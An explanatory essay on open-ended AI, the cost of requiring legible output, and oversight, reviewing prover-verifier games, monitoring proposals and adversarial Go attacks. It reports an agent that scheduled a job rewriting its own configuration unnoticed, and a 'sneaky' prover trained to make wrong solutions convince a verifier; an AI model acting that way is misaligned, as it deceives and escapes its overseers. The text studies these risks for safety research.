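# The capability cost of requiring open-ended AI systems to produce work that people can check and learn from

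## What does it mean for an open-ended system's output to be learnable or legible?

An open-ended system keeps producing new things, such as game strategies, programs, proofs or designs. Biological evolution is the standard natural example, and human science and technology together are another. Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce living processes in software, have pursued open-endedness since the 1990s. AI researchers have since taken up the goal, reasoning that even a machine that has learned everything people know must go beyond that knowledge to discover anything.

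An open-ended AI system may produce work that nobody can follow. One safety proposal is therefore to require such systems to produce only work that people can check and learn from. This requirement can reduce performance, and researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Its size, and whether it ever goes away, depend a lot on what exactly is required. Writers use "learnable", "legible", "checkable" and "interpretable" almost interchangeably, but the words mean different things.

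### AlphaGo and POET

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal definition of open-endedness and applies it to existing systems. Two of its examples illustrate the definition.

AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go. It improved by playing against itself, and at every stage of training it had a policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing a move in any position. If we treat the sequence of policies as the system's output, each policy is an artifact, the term for any single thing an open-ended system makes. The later policies surprised expert players by winning with moves that professionals would rarely play. Players could study the program's games and do better against it afterwards, but further training kept producing policies that beat them again.

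POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, 2019) maintains a population of pairs, each made up of a simulated terrain and an agent learning to cross it. The program makes small random changes to the terrains, looks for ones that separate the good agents from the bad, and occasionally moves an agent from one terrain to another. Some terrains are too hard for an agent to learn by training on them directly, but an agent that has picked up skills on other terrains can learn to cross them. An intermediate result that leads to a later, more valuable one is called a stepping stone. The random changes keep the terrains unpredictable, but because each change is small, a terrain's ancestry is a good guide to what it looks like now, and someone who has watched the process for a while can learn to anticipate the terrains it produces.

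Neither system can continue indefinitely. AlphaGo is limited to Go, and POET will stall once its agents can cross every terrain its settings allow.

### The definition

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended to an observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. The observer is a person, a group or another model that looks at the artifacts and tries to predict later ones.

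In symbols, the system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. The observer has seen everything up to artifact t and uses it to predict some later artifact T. The loss ℓ(t,T) measures how wrong the prediction turns out to be, and the E below averages over any randomness in the artifacts. Novelty is the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

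Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment t. However hard some future artifact is to predict, a still harder one lies further on. Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Pick any future artifact. An observer who has seen more of the history predicts it better than one who has seen less.

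In the informal version of the definition, a research student reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and current particle physics far out of reach, so the line of work is novel. The line of work is also learnable if reading the earlier papers makes the latest one easier to predict. The student will ignore some features, such as the font. In the formal version, the observer uses a loss function to specify in advance which features of an artifact are worth predicting.

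Learnability is a stricter condition than novelty. Output is novel if a harder artifact eventually turns up, even if easy ones come in between, but it is learnable only if every additional artifact helps a learner with every future one. Few real students find that everything they read helps with everything they read later. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strict and sketch a looser version, in which an additional artifact may fail to help as long as that is unlikely.

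To illustrate the two conditions, suppose a system has produced four artifacts and the observer has the following losses.

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 2 | Loss on artifact 3 | Loss on artifact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Two | – | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Three | – | – | 1.2 |

The losses rise along the rows, which shows novelty. An observer who stopped learning after one artifact has losses of 2, 3 and 4 on the next three, and one who stopped after two has losses of 1.5 and 2.5. Four artifacts can't fully establish novelty, because the definition also requires a harder artifact to come after artifact 4. The output is also learnable, because the losses decrease down the columns as the observer sees more of the earlier artifacts. For artifact 4, the loss drops from 4 to 2.5 to 1.2.

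Hughes and colleagues use two noisy televisions to show that neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. The first shows uniform random static. Once a viewer has learned that every pixel is equally likely to be anything, there is nothing more to learn, and later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The static is therefore learnable but not novel, and the rows would be flat in a table like the one above. On the second television, somebody keeps switching the channel to a new, arbitrary pattern of noise. Each switch brings something the viewer hadn't modelled, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't help the viewer predict it. This output is novel but not learnable, and the columns would be flat. Most people would call both televisions boring, and neither is open-ended under the definition.

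A weaker observer of the invented system might have the same losses on artifacts 2 and 3, but a loss of 4 on artifact 4 whether it has seen one, two or three artifacts. The losses still rise along each row, but they no longer fall down the last column. The system is therefore not learnable for this observer, and so not open-ended for it, even though it produces the same four artifacts.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. AlphaZero (AlphaGo's more general successor) surprises an average Go player earlier in its training than it surprises an expert. At some point its policies also stop being learnable for the average player, who can't work out how to improve by studying so strange a style. An oracle who already knew perfect play wouldn't find the system open-ended either, because no policy would be novel. Hughes and colleagues make the same point with a machine that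 designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and a superintelligent alien isn't surprised by them. Only an engineering student, who falls between the two, finds the system open-ended.

The formal condition is weaker than the everyday word "learnable" suggests. In the table, an observer who studies everything gets better at predicting the next artifact (2, then 1.5, then 1.2), but the definition doesn't require this. If the losses were instead 2, 4 and 8 after one artifact, 3 and 6 after two, and 4 after three, the rows would still rise and the columns would still fall, but the same observer's loss on the next artifact would go 2, 3, 4. Studying each artifact would improve the observer's predictions of later ones, yet each new artifact would be harder to predict than the last. A rule that required learnability only in this sense would therefore let a system become steadily harder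 to predict for the people watching it. The condition is also about prediction, and a person can learn to predict what a program will do without being able to say why.

An observer watches for a finite period, so Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a vast space of simulated tasks, where novelty levelled off after about a month of training. Human memory is also a limit, since an observer who forgets the early artifacts stops benefiting from them.

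By this standard, today's large language models, taken as trained once on a fixed collection of data, are not open-ended for any observer able to model that data, because their output has a fixed distribution. This is a problem for studying how much capability is lost by requiring legibility, since most of the measurements come from language models. The gap between language models and open-ended systems may be narrowing. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which adopts the same definition, places many current systems, including language models with added memory and agents that modify themselves, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and argues that the training process itself satisfies the definition.

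*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) defines open-endedness without an observer. It measures whether an agent must keep acquiring information, at a rate that does not fade to zero, to keep improving its performance. This definition does not require any person to learn anything. Whether learnability to people is part of open-endedness or an extra requirement therefore depends partly on the definition. Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, a system that no human observer can learn from any longer has stopped being open-ended for humans, however much it goes on achieving.

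### Checking, following, learning, interpreting

When a system produces a proof, a program or a design, people might want to check it, follow it, learn from it, or interpret the system that made it. An output can meet one of these demands and fail the others.

Checkability has the clearest definition. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it using a prover, the model that writes a solution, and a verifier, usually a weaker model that judges whether the solution is right. The definition requires both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim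 and Lee, 2026) relaxes completeness to require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the rest. This change is sensible because it separates whether a solution is correct from whether the verifier can tell. Neural networks can't fully satisfy either version, so in practice Kirchner and colleagues accept a verifier that is usually right and hard to fool with limited effort.

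People usually call an explanation legible if a person or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot any error in it, which is how Kirchner and colleagues define the term. Others use the word more loosely. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently, so two studies of it can measure different things. Some researchers use another AI model in place of a person to test whether a model's reasoning can be read and followed. Others have a model look for meaningless text, and others ask human readers directly. Roytburg and colleagues instead measure whether a weaker model, shown part of the reasoning, can use it to reach the right answer.

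The looser definitions are risky because good prose can pass for good reasoning. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to be recognisable by their bad mathematical writing, but that "AI has broken that signal". A proof that reads smoothly may still be false. The soundness half of checkability is meant to rule this out by testing the verifier against wrong solutions written to look right.

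The definition by Hughes and colleagues requires that an observer can learn from the system's artifacts, so that studying one prepares them for the next. A person can follow a long multiplication line by line without becoming better prepared for new mathematics.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the clearest example of output that can be checked but not learned from. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem bearing on the prime numbers. By his account, the printed proof would be far too long for any human to check. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program tests each step of a proof against the axioms of logic. The organisation that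 develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The proof has therefore been checked about as firmly as anything can be, by a verifier far simpler than the system that wrote it, but mathematicians can't learn from it in that form because no one can read it. They gain the knowledge that the statement is true, which is worth having, but nothing that would prepare them for the next proof of the kind.

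A manuscript written for human readers can fall short in much the same way. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the dense 166-page proof was correct but had so far learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". His remark suggests that people may learn more from an artifact later, if somebody puts the same result in a clearer form. The verdict on the Riemann proof is therefore provisional.

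People can also learn from work that they can't fully check. Go players learned from AlphaGo's moves even though no one could prove that those moves were the best available. They relied on the game records, the results, and improvements in their own play. A strict checking requirement would have excluded some of the moves they learned from.

Interpreting a system means working out how it arrived at its output, which researchers try to do by examining the computations inside the model. Kirchner and colleagues call this property explainability and treat it as separate from legibility. An explanation in this sense describes the model's reasoning, whether good or bad, while a legible solution lets a reader judge the answer without considering how the model found it. They note that either can exist without the other, and add that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are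 high. Many people would dispute that last claim. A reader who can verify each solution but knows nothing about the system that produced it has little basis for predicting what the system will do on tasks where solutions are hard to verify.

### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the performance a system loses by being trained or constrained to be legible, compared with a system optimized for performance alone. The term derives from "alignment tax", which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry defines as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. In a 2022 blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided that cost into three: lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and delay before deployment. The idea of a legibility tax comes from Leike, but the phrase does not appear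 in his post. Kirchner and colleagues, including Leike, used it two years later and cited him for it. They seem to have coined the phrase, and Kim and Lee credit them with it.

The most familiar measure is accuracy. A team trains one model to be right and another to be both right and legible, then subtracts the second model's accuracy from the first's. Kim and Lee report that in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the legible model scored 60 percent on grade-school mathematics and the other scored 80. Leike points out that training for alignment sometimes raises benchmark scores, in which case the gap is negative. Results from school arithmetic can't be used to predict how much a system like POET would lose under a similar rule, because every arithmetic problem comes with a known answer.

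Leike preferred to state lost performance in computation, because computation has a price. If the constrained model needs T percent more computation when answering questions to match the unconstrained model's performance, the tax is T percent. For a model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. Leike's other example is a model that needs four answers on 10 percent of its tasks, and he put its tax at 40 percent. A commenter under his post on the forum LessWrong corrected this to 30 percent, because four times the computation on 10 percent of tasks plus the usual amount on the other 90 percent comes to 130 percent of the original total.

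Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive for a company selling a model in a competitive market, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable for AI systems doing safety research. If such research would otherwise take 1 percent of the cost of developing a new model, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to only 11 percent. An open-ended system built for scientific discovery could fall into either category, depending on whether its owner faces competition.

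The burden can also be measured in time. Leike counted the months between having a trained model and having one fit to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and about three by the time he wrote, once the tools existed. Requiring that people learn from the output adds the time readers need, which he had no reason to consider. If an open-ended system must wait until somebody has understood an artifact before building on it, the system can progress only as fast as people can understand its work.

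The last unit, discoveries never made, is the hardest to count. Leike's conversion into computing assumes that the constrained system can get back to level Z if it tries for long enough. Sometimes it can't, because every route to a result passes through an artifact that the rule forbids. Extra attempts then don't help, and the tax can't be expressed as a finite amount of computing. The rule can even block a result that everybody could understand, since a stepping stone to it may be unreadable. Ordinary benchmarks won't measure this loss because they only test for answers that somebody has already found.

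## Why require that people can learn from what the system makes?

Requiring that people can learn from an open-ended system's work might prevent discoveries, so the requirement needs a good reason. Hughes and colleagues argue that people must understand the work both to keep the system safe and to get any use out of it. These claims need separate arguments because a system could be safe or useful without being both.

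### The oversight argument

Written out in steps, the safety argument runs as follows.

1. People can keep an open-ended system safe only by overseeing and directing it.
2. To do that in an informed way, they must at least partly understand the significance of the new artifacts.
3. The artifacts grow more complex, so people will lose this understanding unless the designers do something to preserve it.
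4. Therefore any open-ended system worth building must be able to "bring human observers along with it".

The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because understanding why an artifact matters is often easier than checking or following it. A person could see that a program breaks a widely used encryption scheme, and decide how to respond, without understanding how the program works. But learnability in the formal sense may not be enough, because it concerns only prediction.

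Containment can also keep a system safe, so a sceptic would probably start by disputing the first premise. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an AI system that modifies both its own behaviour and the procedure by which it improves itself. Its developers ran it in a sandbox, on tasks and metrics they had chosen in advance, which is a protection that doesn't depend on anyone understanding each modification. They concede that such safeguards may stop working as these systems become more capable, and that the systems could change faster than people can audit them. Even so, they don't think safety has to mean full interpretability. They describe the problem as weighing the benefits against how much people are willing to delegate without constant checking. That is reasonable for a system that keeps doing the same kind of thing, but an open-ended system is built to keep doing new things, so a good track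 record is weaker evidence that it will stay safe.

Understanding is also not enough for control. Hughes and colleagues point out that an open-ended system often has no stated objective that a designer could adjust, and that it is unpredictable by design. A system free to explore all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems. People would need ways to steer it, and it would need to alert them to unexpected and important artifacts.

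Their definition allows any observer, including an AI, but they give priority to humans for safety. A superhuman system may remember far more than a person can, so it could keep finding its own output novel and learnable after people no longer did. If the system were the only observer that counted, it would still meet the definition.

### The usefulness argument

The argument from usefulness is shorter.

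1. People build open-ended systems to get artifacts that are valuable to people.
2. A superhuman system will interest people only as far as they can learn to understand it.
3. Therefore a system nobody can learn from is of little value to people, even if it is safe.

Hughes and colleagues assert the second premise without defending it at length, and the conclusion needs a stronger premise, because a thing can be useful without being interesting in this sense. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) classes AlphaFold's results as superhuman but so far unlearnable, because they have given people a tool but no new intuitions about proteins. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes the general possibility that people could test, verify or use a machine's proof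 or technology without having the concepts to understand why it works.

The argument is stronger when the work is meant to produce understanding. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) argues that if the point of mathematics is to develop concepts that organise what people know and let them ask new questions, a superhuman search that nobody can follow leaves out something essential. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) extends the demand to science in general, arguing that an AI scientist should teach its discoveries so that people don't have to accept them on authority.

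A defender could also argue that the requirement helps people contribute to later discoveries. Hughes and colleagues observe that human technology can keep advancing only because people compress what they know into a form that their collective memory can hold. A biologist can use a predicted protein shape today, but if nobody learns from the prediction, the next idea has to come from the machine too. AlphaFold is a single trained model, not an open-ended system, so it can't show how much depending on the machine would matter over a long run of discoveries.

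### Control and creativity

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives a reason to expect that controlling an open-ended search will mean giving something up. In ordinary machine learning, a designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In an open-ended search, the designer has an ideal objective, which is the outcome they hope for, but can only set explicit incentives, which are what the search rewards. Any learning agents the search produces also acquire incentives of their own.

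Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as a case study, treating it as if somebody had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution explicitly rewarded only survival and reproduction. It gave humans desires that used to serve reproduction, but humans then invented birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues don't see this gap between incentive and behavior only as a fault. They think nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from people going beyond what evolution rewarded, so a designer who had held the agents tightly to that reward would have lost it.

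To illustrate the trade-off, they imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The controlled society would probably make much slower progress, while the free one might publish a better way of making biological weapons. The comparison makes a cost plausible but doesn't show how large it is. Their evidence from nature on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest failed to control it and did great ecological damage.

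Six years later, *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) drew a similar conclusion about AI systems that extend their own standards of evaluation. The mechanism that would make these systems open-ended would also make them hard to constrain, so designers would have to build in human oversight from the start.

A learnability requirement is milder than the central agency in the story. It limits the form of the system's results and leaves the system free to choose its subjects, though it may still block some stepping stones.

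### Estimating the harm of future artifacts

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, ask what it would mean to call an open-ended system safe. They define the estimated risk of a future artifact as

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}\left[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t\right].$$

Here A with subscript t′ is the future artifact, h is the harm it would do, and M with subscript t is the observer's predictive state, which is whatever the observer has learned to expect from the artifacts seen up to time t. The artifact counts as acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails when

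$$\exists\, t<t'<t^{*}:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^{*}})>\epsilon.$$

Suppose the threshold is 1, and an observer who has seen ten artifacts estimates a risk of 0.2 for artifact 11 and 3 for artifact 50. Approving the whole system because artifact 11 looked safe would be a mistake, since artifact 50 is over the threshold. People have to keep estimating safety in this sense, because judging one artifact safe gives them little evidence about later and stranger ones.

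In the formula, the same observer makes both estimates at the same moment, so this observer already expects trouble at artifact 50 and can prepare for it. The formula leaves out the most worrying case, in which the observer also puts artifact 50 at 0.2 and is wrong. Novelty makes such errors more likely, because an observer who stops learning will always face artifacts that are harder to predict. But novelty doesn't prove that a dangerous artifact is coming, since a surprising artifact may be harmless. Sheth and colleagues likewise say that their parallel formula for alignment with human values doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

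Learnability helps most here, because the observer can study artifacts 11 to 49 and predict artifact 50 better than before. Without it, studying those artifacts may not help at all. Learnability helps with safety only if the observer is learning about the features that cause harm. A chemist who gets better at predicting how strongly a system's new compounds bind to their target may still not know which ones are poisonous.

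The practical evidence comes from agents built on language models, which are far from open-ended. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. The case shows that an approval can go out of date even when the system isn't very inventive, but we can't estimate from it how often this would happen in a more inventive system.

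### Remedies and their cost

Ecoffet and colleagues want researchers to develop automatic interpretability, meaning methods for working out how a newly invented design functions without years of manual analysis. They also suggest letting people choose which artifacts survive, change the incentives during a run, or stop an agent that misbehaves. Because this takes a lot of human attention, models trained on human preferences could do some of it. Another proposal, selective discovery, is to find good artifacts without ever trying a catastrophic one. A simple test would be to discover as many ways of moving as possible without ever crashing into a wall.

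Sheth and colleagues propose layers of monitoring, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks every artifact and passes suspicious ones to a more capable monitor. They also propose oversight systems that evolve together with the system they oversee. They would forbid some actions outright and keep exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. Their proposal closest to a learnability requirement is a complexity budget, which limits how much artifacts may change from one to the next. POET's terrains are learnable because each change to them is small, so such a budget could plausibly keep other systems learnable too.

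Neither paper estimates how much of a burden its remedies would impose. Ecoffet and colleagues ask how great the burden of avoiding dangerous regions at a given level of confidence would be, but they leave the question open and say they offer "few confident recommendations". Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that putting safety first might slow progress. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third, but they support this with examples rather than a proof or measurement.

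They report that FunSearch, a DeepMind program that uses a language model to write and improve other programs, needed about a million iterations to find a new method for packing items into bins. If a person spent one minute reading one program from each iteration, the reading would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. Any rule that covers every artifact will therefore have to rely heavily on automated judges.

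### Does learnability make a system safe?

A system whose work people can no longer follow stops counting as open-ended for them, but it can keep running and building on its own work. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that the definition prevents this. They treat human understanding as part of the minimum specification for a system they would want anyone to build. They also note that researchers can measure open-endedness by testing how well people predict a system, so a falling score could serve as a warning, though somebody would still have to act on it.

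Learnable artifacts can also be more dangerous, because more people can use a clear method for making a nerve agent than an obscure one. The best reply is that overseers who understand the method can recognise that it is dangerous and withhold it. The requirement can name a small group of reviewers as the observer, so it doesn't oblige anyone to teach the public. But reviewers can withhold an artifact only while it is still just information, and Hughes and colleagues warn that the danger grows when a system acts on its environment immediately.

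Learnability also doesn't guarantee that a system has explored its whole subject. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself much as AlphaZero did. The researchers trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large loop of stones and then captures the loop. Human experts learned this strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

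*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. In the second, Tseng and colleagues trained another version through nine rounds of attack and defence. In the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network. Attacks defeated all three. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games when the defender searched enough to play at a superhuman level, but did worse when the defender searched more. Training the attacker took under 5 percent of the computation used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that meets only opponents that choose moves as it does may never explore such positions.

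This evidence applies to open-ended systems better than most, because Hughes and colleagues count self-play programs like KataGo as open-ended within their narrow domain. A person could have studied KataGo's games for years and learned a lot about strong play without ever coming across the weakness.

The best reply is that coverage is a separate problem with separate remedies. *NOVA* (2026) models discovery as a loop in which a system generates candidates, verifies them and retrains on those it accepts. It gives conditions under which the loop will eventually find everything in a finite domain, and traces failures to forgetting, poor exploration, and verifiers that reject good candidates or accept bad ones. In this model, human input is especially valuable where the system has almost no chance of finding the missing artifact alone. People who have followed the work are better placed to provide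 that input. The Go attack partly supports this reply. After a machine found the attack, people understood it well enough to teach beginners how to defend against it, although nobody has managed to train the programs to do the same.

### Describing a system and imposing a rule

Experts could learn from AlphaGo although nobody trained it to be learnable, so its learnability did not weaken its play. Learnability reduces a system's capability only when designers impose it as a rule and the rule prevents the system from making something it otherwise would have made. How much is lost depends on the kind of rule.

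Suppose a system can get from artifact A to artifact C only through artifact B, and people can learn from A and C but not from B. A filter discards B before the system can build on it, so C never appears. A reward term lowers B's score, but B may survive if it performs well enough. To calculate the reward term, the designers could use what Hughes and colleagues call a proxy observer, a model inside the system that guides it towards work the real observer will find novel and learnable. If the model's judgement differs from people's, the search may produce work that only the model finds learnable.

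A release condition applies only to what leaves the system, so the system can keep and use B. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), a framework for using generative AI without losing human understanding, takes this approach. It allows opaque AI to help with exploration but requires that people be able to inspect whatever stays in routine use. Under such a rule, C is released, and the main drawback is the time it takes to explain it.

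A release condition is enough for the usefulness argument, which concerns only what people receive. It does much less for oversight, because the system keeps building on artifacts that nobody understands, and any agents inside it may act before anyone considers a release. The oversight argument is therefore a reason to want a filter or a reward term, which are more likely than a release condition to prevent discoveries.

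Each rule also needs a test of whether people have learned anything. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having a model use examples and quizzes to teach a person one of its concepts, perhaps from superhuman chess, and then measuring how accurately the person can identify the concept in new positions. Someone could pass by learning to recognise a pattern without knowing why it matters. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* sets a harder test of whether scientists taught by the AI can solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before. This is closer to what the oversight argument needs, but it takes far more of the scientists' time. A filter would have to run such a test, or an automated substitute, on every artifact, while a release condition needs it only for the artifacts that people want to use.

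## What does it cost to train a model to give checkable answers, and can the cost be removed?

An experimenter who knows the right answer can fairly easily test whether people can check a solution by asking them if it is correct and counting their mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues based their 2024 experiment at OpenAI on this kind of test, and their experiment is still the main measurement of the legibility tax. Their models solved grade-school word problems, each with one known answer, which is very different from open-ended discovery. But the experiment shows how a tax can arise, and Kim and Lee have since proposed a way to remove it.

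### How the game works

The training method adapts the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021 and tried on toy problems. The prover is a large language model, and the verifier is a much smaller one that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, picked at random. It earns reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The same network plays both roles, and only its instructions differ.

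The sneaky prover is used to improve soundness, the half of checkability that concerns wrong solutions. A verifier trained only on honest mistakes might accept any solution that is neatly laid out. The sneaky prover finds wrong solutions that the current verifier accepts, and the next verifier is trained on them.

Write v for the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. Let q be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. In the theoretical version of the game, the prover's reward r(v, q) must satisfy

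$$r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1,v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,1)\ \text{ whenever } v_1>v_2.$$

The prover earns more for any solution that suits its role than for any that doesn't, however convincing. Among solutions that suit the role, more convincing ones earn more. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can, the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. Their proof assumes the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, and training may never find the equilibrium, so the theorem describes the goal of training but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

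Each round of training first trains the verifier on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions, then uses reinforcement learning to train the prover against that verifier on a separate half of the problems. The prover's new solutions are added to the mix for the next verifier. Both models restart from their original weights every round, so any progress between rounds comes from giving the verifier better examples.

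### One problem through the rounds

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) prints several answers to the same problem, in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The father is therefore 45.

In round 1 the helpful prover calculates that Aliya is 3, Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, and her father is 5 × 9 = 45. The sneaky prover's solution matches this almost word for word until the last line, which gives 5 × 9 as 36. Solutions like that go into the next verifier's training data, and a verifier that has learned to check multiplication will reject them. By round 3 the sneaky prover multiplies correctly but sets up the problem wrong, giving Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. To catch this, a reader has to compare the equation with the wording of the question.

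The reward that worked best in practice differs from the one in the theory. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to Shawna's problem, and the verifier scores them relative to the group's average as follows. The scores are invented, but the rewards follow the published rule.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3 | 3 | −3 |
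| Wrong, with the subtle mistake | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, with an obvious slip | −4 | −1 | −1 |

If the verifier scores a solution above the average, the prover earns that score when the solution suits its role and loses the same amount when it doesn't. Every solution scored below the average gets −1. A helpful prover therefore gets the same reward for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing as for an obvious mistake. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule so that being convincing would come first.

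They also tried a reward that puts correctness first, as the theory requires, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. A very small model trained to guess which role had produced a solution kept succeeding under the correctness-first reward, but did no better than chance by the last round under the preferred reward. The legible model may therefore have lost some accuracy because the preferred reward gives accuracy less weight. How much is unknown, because they didn't test the alternative on people.

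### What it did to accuracy and to readers

In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They made nearly 16,000 judgments. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They also excluded about a third of the problems in each round, because a model's sampled solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect.

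As a comparison, OpenAI trained the same prover with a reward only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several different ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

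Over the rounds of checkability training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the model's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as they judged solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The model trained for checkability gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies only in graphs, which Kim and Lee read as 60 percent for the checkability-trained model and 80 percent for the correctness-only model. If that reading is right, the original model started at around 40 percent.

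The experiment gives decent evidence that the training makes honest work easier for people to judge, but very little that it makes people harder to fool. The contractors in the main study saw solutions from the helpful prover, so any mistakes were honest ones. Only the ten people in an earlier pilot saw solutions written to fool a reader, and they got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as the rounds went on. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue probably affected the results.

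### How weak can the verifier be?

The main results come from a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computation used for initial training). Training went much the same way with verifiers that had up to about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute.

When the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training broke down. Asked about the age of Shawna's father, the prover wrote repeatedly that it would introduce "some useful concepts" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool from one round to the next.

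Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to judge the work, and that one too similar to the prover makes mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily predict. They also note that they tuned the training for the thousandth-size verifier and reused those settings for the others, so some of the failures may come from poor tuning. Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. When they trained new sneaky provers purely to attack the verifiers, a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size resisted all of them after the first round, while the smaller one had exploitable weaknesses until round 4.

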